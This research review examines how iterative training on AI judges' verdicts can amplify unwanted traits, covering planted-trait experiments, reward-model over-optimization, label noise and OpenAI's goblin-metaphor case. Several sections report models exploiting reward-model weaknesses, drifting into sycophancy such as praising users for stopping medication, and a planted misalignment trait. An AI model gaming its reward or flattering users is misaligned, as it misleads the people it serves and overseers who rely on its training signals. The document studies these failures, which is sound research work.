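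Random loss can reduce variety even when a judge scores the answers. In the $t$-round formula, two equally scored ways of solving a problem keep their relative shares, so a 70–30 split stays 70–30. The formula therefore can't explain why a model would drop one of them, but finite samples and the network's tendency to generalize can. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyzes this kind of narrowing in reinforcement learning and derives when training favors one way of expressing a solution over others that use the same strategy.

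### Collapse theory with selection

A verifier can prevent collapse without being especially accurate. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, analyze a classifier that trains on labels written by another model. If a share $p$ of the labels is wrong, and a verifier keeps correct labels with probability $\phi$ and wrong ones with probability $\psi$, then in the simplest case training succeeds with unlimited data when

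$$(1-p)\,\phi > p\,\psi$$

The verifier must keep more correct labels than wrong ones. If 40% of labels are correct, a verifier that keeps 80% of the correct labels and 30% of the wrong ones meets this condition, because out of every 100 labels it keeps 32 correct and 18 wrong. If it instead keeps 60% of the wrong ones, it keeps 32 correct and 36 wrong, and more data then make the classifier reliably wrong.

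An AI judge plays a similar role to this verifier, and the result allows for new prompts and for answers from stronger opponents. However, the result covers one training step on a task with right and wrong labels, and it assumes that errors are random. A judge that is right on most pairs may be wrong on most pairs where the worse answer is longer, and a language model can learn that pattern separately.

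*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the setting closest to repeated judging. A generator produces several candidates, a user picks one according to the Bradley-Terry model, and the next generator trains on the picks. The paper proves that the average reward rises every round and that the generator eventually produces only candidates with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grows, the update approaches the $t$-round formula with $\beta = 1$. Mixing in a fixed share of real data keeps the generator closer to its starting point.

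Drift is slower with two candidates per prompt. A style that starts in 50% of responses and has a score advantage of 0.5 rises to 56%, 62% and 68% over three rounds, compared with 62%, 73% and 82% in the limit of many candidates.

The theorem applies to a loop in which the target model writes all the answers and an outside judge never changes. It doesn't require the preferences to be human or wise, so with an AI judge it guarantees that the loop will maximize that judge's preferences, including its mistaken ones. The theorem also covers new prompts, as long as the judge's preferences are the same on all of them.

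With stronger opponents, the assumption that each generation trains on its own output no longer holds, which limits the drift from imitation. If half of the opponents' answers use the style and the judge picks the better of two, 56% of the winning answers use it. The opponents don't change, so the share stays at 56% in later rounds. This limit disappears if developers use trained models as opponents, as Luo and colleagues did with WizardLM-2-8x22B. The new model could then learn an earlier judge's preference from the opponent's answers.

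## Controlled experiments on drift across rounds

Most experiments on repeated training can't cleanly separate drift from improvement, because nobody knows the true quality of the answers. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by planting a trait in a model and measuring whether it grew from round to round. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained on a small reward model and measured how far its scores departed from those of a large one, which they treated as the truth. In both experiments, the results depended heavily on whether a round continued from the last model or restarted from an earlier one.

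### Seven planted traits

Roe and colleagues chose seven traits: sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, superstitious optimism ("lucky"), a mystical and effusive tone ("bliss"), pessimism about Nvidia's stock, and misalignment, which they induced with examples of reckless financial advice. They created a seed model by training on a small set of AI-written examples that strongly showed one trait. Each model then generated the text used to train the next, in some runs for 20 rounds.

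GPT-4o-mini rated each model's answers from 1 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. Each trait had 12 test prompts that gave it an opening without asking for it, such as a request for advice before a job interview. The researchers counted a trait as growing if

$$\max_{j\ge 4}\,\big[s(M_j)-s(M_{\text{seed}})\big]\ \ge\ 15$$

where $s$ is a model's trait score, $M_{\text{seed}}$ the seed model and $M_j$ the model $j$ rounds later. They chose 15 points to stay above the random variation in the ratings. The rule ignores early jumps, but one high score in any round from the fourth onward is enough to meet it. It also can't register growth in a seed model that already scores above 85.

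### Imitation rarely strengthened a trait

For SFT, the researchers used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which answered open-ended requests for advice about work, health and personal dilemmas. In most runs, each round trained a fresh copy of the initial model, so the trait could pass from one round to the next only through the text. The trait usually held steady or faded. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, the bliss score stayed roughly constant, and with enough seed examples the trait lasted 20 rounds without growing.

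Traits grew only in runs with little data. In one, Qwen started from 24 seed examples and trained on 40 answers per round, and its lucky score climbed almost to the maximum. But with 26 seed examples, the trait faded to nearly zero by the sixth round. Chance probably explains much of this. If half of a model's answers show a trait, the share in a sample of 30 will typically be off by about 9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points in a sample of 1,000. A few samples that happen to contain more of the trait can therefore raise its level in a small run.

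To test how fragile the growth was, the researchers used new random seeds to rerun settings where it had occurred. They either kept the original seed model or retrained it too.

| Trait | Grew with the original seed model | Grew with a retrained seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Nvidia pessimism | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
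| Hopelessness | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continuing from the last model | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

Hopelessness accounts for 36 of the 43 cases in the middle column, so this trait could grow fairly reliably once a model had it. The total of 1 in 170 is only weakly reassuring, because many of the retrained seed models may never have picked up the trait. For hopelessness, adding just two seed examples raised the trait score from above 5 to above 40, so a small change in training could leave a seed model without a trait that later rounds could amplify.

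The researchers also simulated a slower route, in which future models pretrain on web text that earlier models wrote. They had each model continue neutral openings, such as a headline about a science competition, and trained the next model on the resulting documents. They tested three traits (bliss, misalignment and Nvidia pessimism) on four models, from Llama-3.2-1B to Qwen3-32B. A trait grew in 12 of 270 runs, or 4%. Five of these were for bliss, five for Nvidia pessimism and two for misalignment. In Qwen3-32B, bliss and misalignment grew with 30 documents per round, but held steady or faded with 50. The 4% rate depends on the settings the researchers chose, so it doesn't estimate how often a trait would grow in ordinary pretraining.

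### DPO with the newer answer always preferred

DPO gave a different result. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 100 pairs to plant the trait, then on 40 to 160 new pairs per round. In each new pair, the latest model wrote the chosen answer and the initial model wrote the rejected one.

Roe and colleagues always counted the newer model's answer as better, even if it was worse. No human or AI judge compared the quality of the two answers. They meant this to represent users who consistently prefer the most recent version of a model. The experiment therefore measures how DPO responds to steady pressure in one direction, but it can't show whether a real judge would apply such pressure.

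When each round continued from the previous model, the lucky and bliss traits grew reliably, in some runs to an extreme. Misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment hardly at all. The lucky trait grew in every run with at least 80 pairs per round, across a wide range of KL penalties. In the early rounds, the scores were so close to the initial model's that the 12 test prompts could barely detect a difference, so a developer who tested for the trait only after the first round would probably have found nothing.

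The trait also grew when the rejected answers came from the model from two rounds earlier. In that version, as in DICE, each round pushes the model further in the direction of its latest change.

When every round restarted from the initial model, lucky and misanthropy mostly stayed near their starting levels. Roe and colleagues found one exception, in a run with 600 pairs per round and a constant learning rate instead of a declining one. In that run the trait rose, but only until the second round.

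### Why restarting worked

Roe and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction of training. Each continued round moves the model closer to its predecessor and further from the initial model, so the changes add up. SFT only makes an imperfect copy of the predecessor.

Their other tests support this explanation. Under SFT, hopelessness grew in 16 of 30 repeats when training continued from the last model, compared with 20 of 30 with restarts. Continued training on synthetic documents produced no growth in Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Continuing from the last model therefore isn't enough to make a trait grow. In these tests, it mattered when the training method also pushed the model away from older answers.

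Restarting would protect a model less well if DPO ran to completion. Suppose model $q$ writes all the chosen answers and model $p$ all the rejected ones. With unlimited data, the DPO loss is lowest at

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With restarts, the initial model is both $p$ and the reference. Suppose a trait appears in 10% of the initial model's answers and 20% of the seed model's. At $\beta = 0.4$, the highest value the researchers tried, the share would rise to 46% in the next round and 95% in the one after, despite the restarts. Only a $\beta$ of 1 or more would stop the growth.

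The real runs came nowhere near this optimum. Each round made one pass over at most 160 pairs, two at a time, for at most 80 small updates. Continuing from the last model added these small changes together, while restarting discarded each round's change before making a similar one. This would also explain the exception, since 600 pairs and a constant learning rate bring a single round closer to the optimum. A developer who restarts but trains hard in every round may therefore get less protection than these results suggest.

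### The cost in coherence

Strong growth usually made the answers worse. The lucky model trained with SFT ended up writing almost nothing but rows of good-luck emojis. The misaligned model trained on synthetic documents came to write short, hostile and repetitive text. One hopeless Llama model apologized over and over. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural safeguard, because developers would notice such a model and have no reason to deploy it.

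The safeguard was weaker under continued DPO. GPT-4o-mini's coherence ratings stayed fairly high while the trait grew, although sentences were much shorter by the fourth round. At first, the variety of likely next words increased along with the trait, so the model had not simply settled on a few stock phrases. Coherence dropped sharply in only three of the lucky runs, all with weak KL penalties and at least 120 pairs per round.

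Sycophancy under SFT is another exception. Models that became more sycophantic still wrote fluently while praising users for stopping their medication or maxing out their credit cards. Their answers settled into a template of escalating compliments, but a general coherence check could easily miss that. Raters might also reward sycophancy.

### A large reward model as the truth

Roe and colleagues' experiment doesn't measure quality, so it can't show whether a loop improves a model while the model drifts. Wolf and colleagues could measure both quality and drift, using a setup adapted from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023). A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters replaces human raters, and its scores are treated as the truth. The target model trains only on the scores of a much smaller reward model, which was trained on the gold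 model's verdicts. Over-optimization appears as a widening gap between the two reward models' scores.

The target model was Pythia-410M, a small open language model, after SFT. The small reward models had 70 million or 160 million parameters. Each of the four rounds went as follows:

1. The latest target model writes two answers to each of 1,000 prompts.
2. The gold model decides which answer is better.
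3. The researchers train a new small reward model on these verdicts, with or without those of earlier rounds.
4. PPO trains the target model on the small reward model's scores for 6,000 steps.
5. Every 300 steps, both reward models score the target model's answers to 2,000 held-out prompts.

The KL penalty had almost no effect. With $\beta$ at 0.0001, a KL divergence of 200 reduces the reward by only 0.02 points. This let the researchers observe over-optimization that was almost unchecked, but a developer using a normal penalty should expect less damage.

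In the first round, the gold score rose, then collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and ended below zero. When the researchers pooled all the verdicts and restarted each round from the SFT model, the gap between the two reward models narrowed every round, and in later rounds the gold score stayed positive even far from the starting model. Gains were small after about three rounds. Some over-optimization remained after the fourth round in every version of the loop, and the two reward models still diverged as the target model moved far from its starting point.

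Wolf and colleagues compared several versions of the loop, most of them with eight random seeds and one with four.

| Design choice | Options | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts used to train the reward model | Latest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all rounds pooled | Pooling did best, and sampling did slightly better than using the latest round |
| Reward used in PPO | Latest reward model, the average or minimum score from all rounds' models, or one model with averaged parameters | Little difference with 70M reward models; with 160M, the average and minimum came close to pooling |
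| Starting point of each round | SFT model, last round's finished model, or a blend of last round's start and finish | The SFT model was the most robust, and last round's model did worst |

### Pooling helped mainly by adding data

By the fourth round, the reward model trained on about 4,000 verdicts with pooling and 1,000 with either of the other two options. The fixed-size sample also contained verdicts from every round, yet it did only slightly better than the latest verdicts alone. So most of pooling's benefit probably came from having more verdicts, and little from mixing old and new ones. A developer who could collect 4,000 new verdicts per round might do as well without keeping any old ones, but Wolf and colleagues did not test this.

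Pooling looks less effective in a production system. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot whose developers add each new batch of preferences to the reward model's training data. The added data did not significantly improve the reward model's accuracy on earlier batches. The reward model also predicted only about 55–60% of the preferences in a new batch of ordinary chats before training on it. Each batch seems to have covered largely separate preferences, whereas in Wolf and colleagues' experiment a single gold model applied the same standard to similar prompts every time. However, the reward model's accuracy on old batches is a different measure from the true reward of the model trained with it.

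As Wolf and colleagues describe their loop, every round uses the same prompts, with new answers and new verdicts. If that is right, the steady improvement they found is evidence against the idea that repeated prompts alone caused the reversal in DICE. Stale answers or wrong verdicts would be more likely causes.

### A damaged model rarely recovered

Continuing from the previous round's model worked badly. The target model over-optimized in the first two rounds, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. By the third round, its output had lost so much variety that PPO had few different answers to choose between. When training restarted each round, with verdicts sampled the same way, the score improved every round.

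With blending, each round started from a point between the previous round's starting and final models. The average gold score improved steadily but stayed below that of restarting, and the runs with the worst early over-optimization did not recover. Blending did better with the 160M reward model, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that it might catch up with restarting after more rounds.

### Correct verdicts make this a favorable case

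Suppose the small reward model overrates answers that end with an offer of further help. PPO then trains the target model to end most of its answers that way. In the next round, the gold model compares such answers and its verdicts don't reward the offer, so the new reward model learns to ignore it. In the same way, whenever PPO exploits a weakness in the reward model, the next round produces the verdicts needed to correct it.

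If the judge is biased toward such offers, its new verdicts repeat the mistake. Pooling then adds more wrong verdicts each round, and a larger reward model learns the judge's bias more exactly. More data helped in Wolf and colleagues' experiment because the errors in their loop came from the small reward model's limited training. A 7B reward model surely has biases compared with people, but learning them counts as improvement in this experiment.

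The gold model's verdicts also contained no random errors. Human raters usually disagree about as often as they would if each erred at random on about 15% of pairs. *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) tested the effect of such errors by flipping a share of the labels in three rounds of DPO on Llama-3.2-3B. The first round used existing preference pairs, and in later rounds a 13B reward model labeled the target model's own answers. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-nano preferred the trained model's answers to those of the SFT model.

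| Flipped labels | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3 with a merged reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

With no flipped labels, the model improved in every round. With 10% or 30% flipped, it peaked in round two. The 1.8-point drop in the 10% row is small for a test of 1,000 prompts, but on prompts from another dataset the win rate fell from 57.4% to 51.1%, so the decline is probably real. When most labels were wrong, every round made the model worse. A biased judge can also make the model worse with each round on the kinds of pairs that mislead the judge.

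The last column shows results for a remedy. Fu and Xue averaged the parameters of all the models so far, with learned weights, and used the average as the reference instead of the previous model alone. This keeps the reference closer to the earlier models, and it raised the third-round result in every row. It added 7 points even with no flipped labels, so it must do more than reduce the effect of label errors.

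Accurate feedback may not prevent drift either. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that the target model influences the reward model by producing the examples used to retrain it. In their small simulation, the target model first moved toward the best action and then drifted away, even though the feedback was accurate. This was especially likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true preferences.

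They retrained their reward model on only the 50 most recent examples, so it could easily lose what it had learned elsewhere. Wolf and colleagues guard against that by pooling data. In a test with Llama-3.2-1B, Gauthier and colleagues corrected for the target model's influence by estimating the reward model's errors from how its scores changed between updates. The corrected model won 242 comparisons with the standard one, lost 201, and tied 374. This modest advantage doesn't show that the standard model had collapsed.

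### What restarting removes and what it keeps

The two main experiments support restarting for different reasons. In Roe and colleagues' DPO runs, restarting interrupted a push in one direction, but it also reset the reference model, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. Wolf and colleagues used a KL penalty so weak that the choice of reference model had little effect, so their result is better evidence that the starting point itself matters.

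In a summary on the forum LessWrong, also titled *iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent*, members of Roe's team call restarting "likely unrealistic" as a defense because it would prevent developers from building up improvements. This seems too pessimistic for loops that keep their data. Wolf and colleagues restarted their target model every round, and it still improved because the reward model retained the progress. Arena Learning and SynPO also restarted every round and improved by accumulating training examples. But restarting would discard more progress where most of it is stored in the model's parameters, as in long reinforcement-learning runs on a model's own attempts.

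Loops that keep their data also keep a biased judge's wrong verdicts, so every fresh copy of the model would learn the bias again. Neither experiment combined restarts with a biased judge. Roe and colleagues applied pressure in one direction without judging quality, and Wolf and colleagues judged quality without any bias, but an AI judge's verdicts usually reflect both quality and bias. Drift may occur even when the judge rewards only quality. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found that preference training can amplify an unwanted trait that happens to accompany better answers.

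A less artificial experiment hints that improvement and drift can occur together. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), four rounds of DPO raised a model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 7.6% to 13.1%. Over the same rounds, the model became markedly worse at preferring harmless and honest answers on a separate test.

The effect of model size on drift is also unclear. Roe and colleagues tested SFT on a 70B model, but their DPO results come from a 4B model, and Wolf and colleagues' target model was a tenth of that size. Wolf and colleagues cite earlier work in which the target model's size did not change the shape of the over-optimization curve, but that work covered only one round. A larger model might find subtler weaknesses in a judge, or it might keep enough variety to recover from a bad round. Neither experiment included stronger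 opponents.

Wolf and colleagues' setup could test the missing case if the gold model's training verdicts included a fixed bonus for longer answers and its ground-truth scores did not. Comparing restarts with continued training, and pooled verdicts with recent ones, would show which choices keep a judge's bias from building up. Each four-round run would take about 35 hours on one GPU, plus 18 hours for scoring.

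## Drift in deployed models

The kind of drift seen in laboratory tests of planted traits has reached a product at least once. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why several generations of the company's models wrote more and more metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, one of the styles that ChatGPT users could choose. The company meant to encourage a playful, nerdy tone, but the reward also gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures.

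### How OpenAI traced the habit

After launching GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI looked into complaints that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Its check for verbal tics included "goblin" and "gremlin" only because a safety researcher had noticed the words a few times and asked to add them. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175%, and the use of "gremlin" 52%. A rare word can still be rare after its use nearly triples, and OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming.

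GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, and this time OpenAI broke the mentions down by personality. The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Factors other than the reward could also explain this difference. The Nerdy system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the conversation) told the model to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk more about fantasy games.

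OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained either word with other answers to the same task. The Nerdy reward stood out from the other reward signals. It tended to score answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets, whereas a reward unrelated to these words would do so in about half. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that can produce 76.2% is 21. With 21 independent datasets, such a reward would reach 76.2% or more about once in 75 tries. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, especially as the ChatGPT data had already pointed to the same personality.

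The 76.2% figure is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how much higher the creature answers scored. For the covariance argument, it gives the direction of the pressure but not its strength.

It also doesn't show that the reward favored the words themselves. Playful answers are more likely to mention a goblin, so a reward for playfulness alone would also have favored answers with creatures. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in the same answers and scoring them again, but reports no such test. OpenAI later found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. This suggests a preference for whimsical imagery more than for two particular words.

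### From one personality to every conversation

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the mentions came from other responses. To find out why, it tracked the two words during training, with and without the prompt. Mentions were far more common with the prompt, but they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. For example, if the share of answers with a goblin tripled from 1% to 3% with the prompt, it might have gone from 0.01% to 0.03% without it.

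OpenAI infers that the habit of mentioning creatures spread from the Nerdy training to everything else. That is probably right, but mentions would also have risen in parallel if another part of training had favored creatures under every prompt. OpenAI doesn't report a training run without the Nerdy reward, which could have ruled this out.

The company then describes a feedback loop with five steps:

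1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a verbal tic.
3. The tic becomes more common in the answers that the model writes during reinforcement learning.
4. Developers use some of those answers as examples for SFT.
5. SFT on those examples makes the model more likely to produce the tic.

The first three steps can happen within one model's reinforcement learning. Reusing answers in SFT can then pass the habit to the next model, even if no reward still favors it. Wrong verdicts could survive Arena Learning's restarts in a similar way, because the restarts discarded the model but kept the data.

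The evidence for the last two steps is weaker. OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It doesn't report their number, their share of the data or a comparison with an earlier model's data, and some may have been ordinary fantasy stories. Their effect on GPT-5.5 is therefore an inference. To measure it, OpenAI would have had to train one copy of the model with those examples and another without them. In Roe and colleagues' experiments, a planted trait usually held steady or faded under SFT, so the reused answers may have preserved the habit more than they strengthened it.

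GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had. The reused answers could explain this, but the Nerdy reward could explain it equally well if GPT-5.5's own reinforcement learning still included it. OpenAI doesn't say whether it did, so GPT-5.5's behavior doesn't settle the matter.

The case may not involve an AI judge, since OpenAI mentions only a "reward signal". A simple program could hardly recognize a nerdy tone, so a model probably gave the scores. It could have been a language model following written instructions or a reward model trained on human ratings. The case is therefore good evidence of how far the effects of a slightly wrong reward can spread, but we can learn little from it about how often AI judges produce such rewards.

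### Why the fix came a generation late

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first count of goblin mentions. GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often because most mentions had occurred under that personality's prompt, but the model itself stayed the same. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. Those two measures could only help models trained afterwards, and GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause.

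Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki asked the model to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something that looked more like a goblin, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The company added an instruction to Codex not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other creature unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt and became public on GitHub a few days before OpenAI explained it.

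An instruction like this suppresses the habit without removing it, and OpenAI published a command for running Codex without the instruction. The data filter catches only the words that somebody thought to look for, so if the reward favored whimsy in general, other tics may have passed through. Removing the reward doesn't require a complete list of its effects, but it can't fix answers that earlier models have written.

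### Production models that judge open-ended answers

Several laboratories have disclosed that they train production models on AI judges' verdicts, and in some cases the model judges itself. For example, when Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 in 2025, the model wrote several answers to tasks without a checkable result, such as creative writing, and ranked them by comparing pairs.

Moonshot anchored these judgments in three ways. It first trained the model to judge on public and in-house preference data. It then supplied written criteria, some general and some that its staff wrote for particular kinds of prompts. During reinforcement learning, it kept retraining the judge on answers to tasks with checkable results, in the hope that this would also improve its verdicts on open-ended ones. This retraining could well make the judge better at spotting errors of fact or logic, but it is harder to see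 how it would correct a bias toward certain phrases.

Some of the criteria target known tricks for pleasing a judge. They forbid opening with praise for the question or explaining why the answer is good. They also penalize disclaimers such as "I might be wrong". Moonshot warned that the model may therefore overstate its certainty on ambiguous questions, but gave no measurement of this bias with the warning.

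For the next version, the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a wider use of generative reward models, which are language models that assess an answer in the light of written criteria. They assess coding and search agents as well as chat answers, on qualities that range from helpfulness to visual appeal. Moonshot varies the criteria to make it harder for the model to exploit any one set. (The company has since introduced a much larger model in *Kimi K3* (2026).)

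Some of K2.5's SFT answers came from its predecessors K2 and K2 Thinking, a reasoning version, though the process also included human annotation and several rounds of checking. K2 also checked K2.5's answers to visual puzzles. A habit that K2 acquired by judging itself could therefore reach K2.5 through text that K2 wrote. OpenAI suspects the same route for goblins. There is no evidence that this has happened with K2.5.

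Moonshot's published training formula for K2.5 sets no fixed limit on drift either. Its clipping and penalty both compare the model with the recent version that generated the training answers, not with a frozen reference model.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) merges the roles of judge and answerer more fully. The model under training is also its own generative reward model, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and answering together. Written criteria and what DeepSeek calls a "minimal set" of human annotations anchor the training. The annotations should offer some protection against the bias that judge training produced in Meta-Rewarding. How much protection depends on how many there are and whether DeepSeek renews them as the model changes, but its description of the method covers neither.

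DeepSeek uses this kind of training to produce specialist models. It then trains one final model to match the word probabilities of more than ten specialists on answers the final model writes. If a specialist picked up a habit from judging its own answers, the final model could copy that habit even if no judge scored the final model's answers.

Other developers rely more on standards from outside the model. The judge in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, compares each answer with a fixed reference, so the standard doesn't move as the model changes. StepFun also subtracts points for length and gives no reward to answers with fabricated citations or overconfident claims. The second rule works against the bias that Moonshot warned of in Kimi K2. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Z.ai, combines generative reward models with fixed rules and other trained reward models.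 Its developers also add answers by human experts as "stylistic and qualitative anchors". This may be the most direct protection against a verbal tic, because the model also learns from text written by people.

None of this translates easily into gains per round. Moonshot updated K2's judge continuously, and DeepSeek trains judging and answering at the same time, so neither process divides into rounds like Arena Learning's. In describing their judges, neither company says how many updates it made or how the models scored at successive points in training. StepFun reports a controlled comparison. After 200 training steps, a model trained with a judge that had an extra component called MetaRM scored 0.5% to 3% higher on every benchmark than a model trained with the plain judge. This comparison helps in choosing between the two judges, but it can't show whether a habit was growing under either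 of them. A developer would have to publish the judge's scores over the course of training next to a measure that doesn't depend on the judge to show that.

### Why published cases don't give a rate

The goblin case shows that a small flaw in a reward can create a habit that spreads beyond the prompts the reward was meant for and persists through several releases of a widely used product. It can't show how often this happens, because the public hears of such a habit only if someone notices it and the developer investigates it, finds an explanation and decides to publish.

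Goblins were an easy case at every step because the word is rare, easy to search for, and more funny than embarrassing. A rise from 30% to 33% in the share of answers that agree too readily with the user would be a harder case, because no single word identifies those answers and a change in what people ask could also explain the rise.

This selection can badly distort the overall picture. If models had 10 conspicuous habits and 100 subtle ones, and developers reported half of the conspicuous ones and 2% of the subtle ones, five of the seven reports would concern conspicuous habits, even though these made up only about a tenth of the total.

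In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents of unwanted model behavior from the previous six months, along with a framework for reporting more of them. Pearl (2026) reports in *‘Be Transparent Only If Asked’* that the company intends to publish such incidents sooner, whether or not it has fully explained or fixed them. The number of reports may therefore rise even if the models behave no worse.

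To estimate a rate, a developer would have to start from the rewards instead of complaints. It could audit a random sample of its reward signals for a list of traits chosen in advance, and publish the results even where it found nothing. This is harder than confirming a suspicion, which is what OpenAI did. If a developer tested 10,000 words against a reward that none of them affected, the usual 5% significance threshold would flag about 500 by chance. A much stricter threshold would remove nearly all of these false alarms, but it would also miss weak preferences, which can build up over many rounds.
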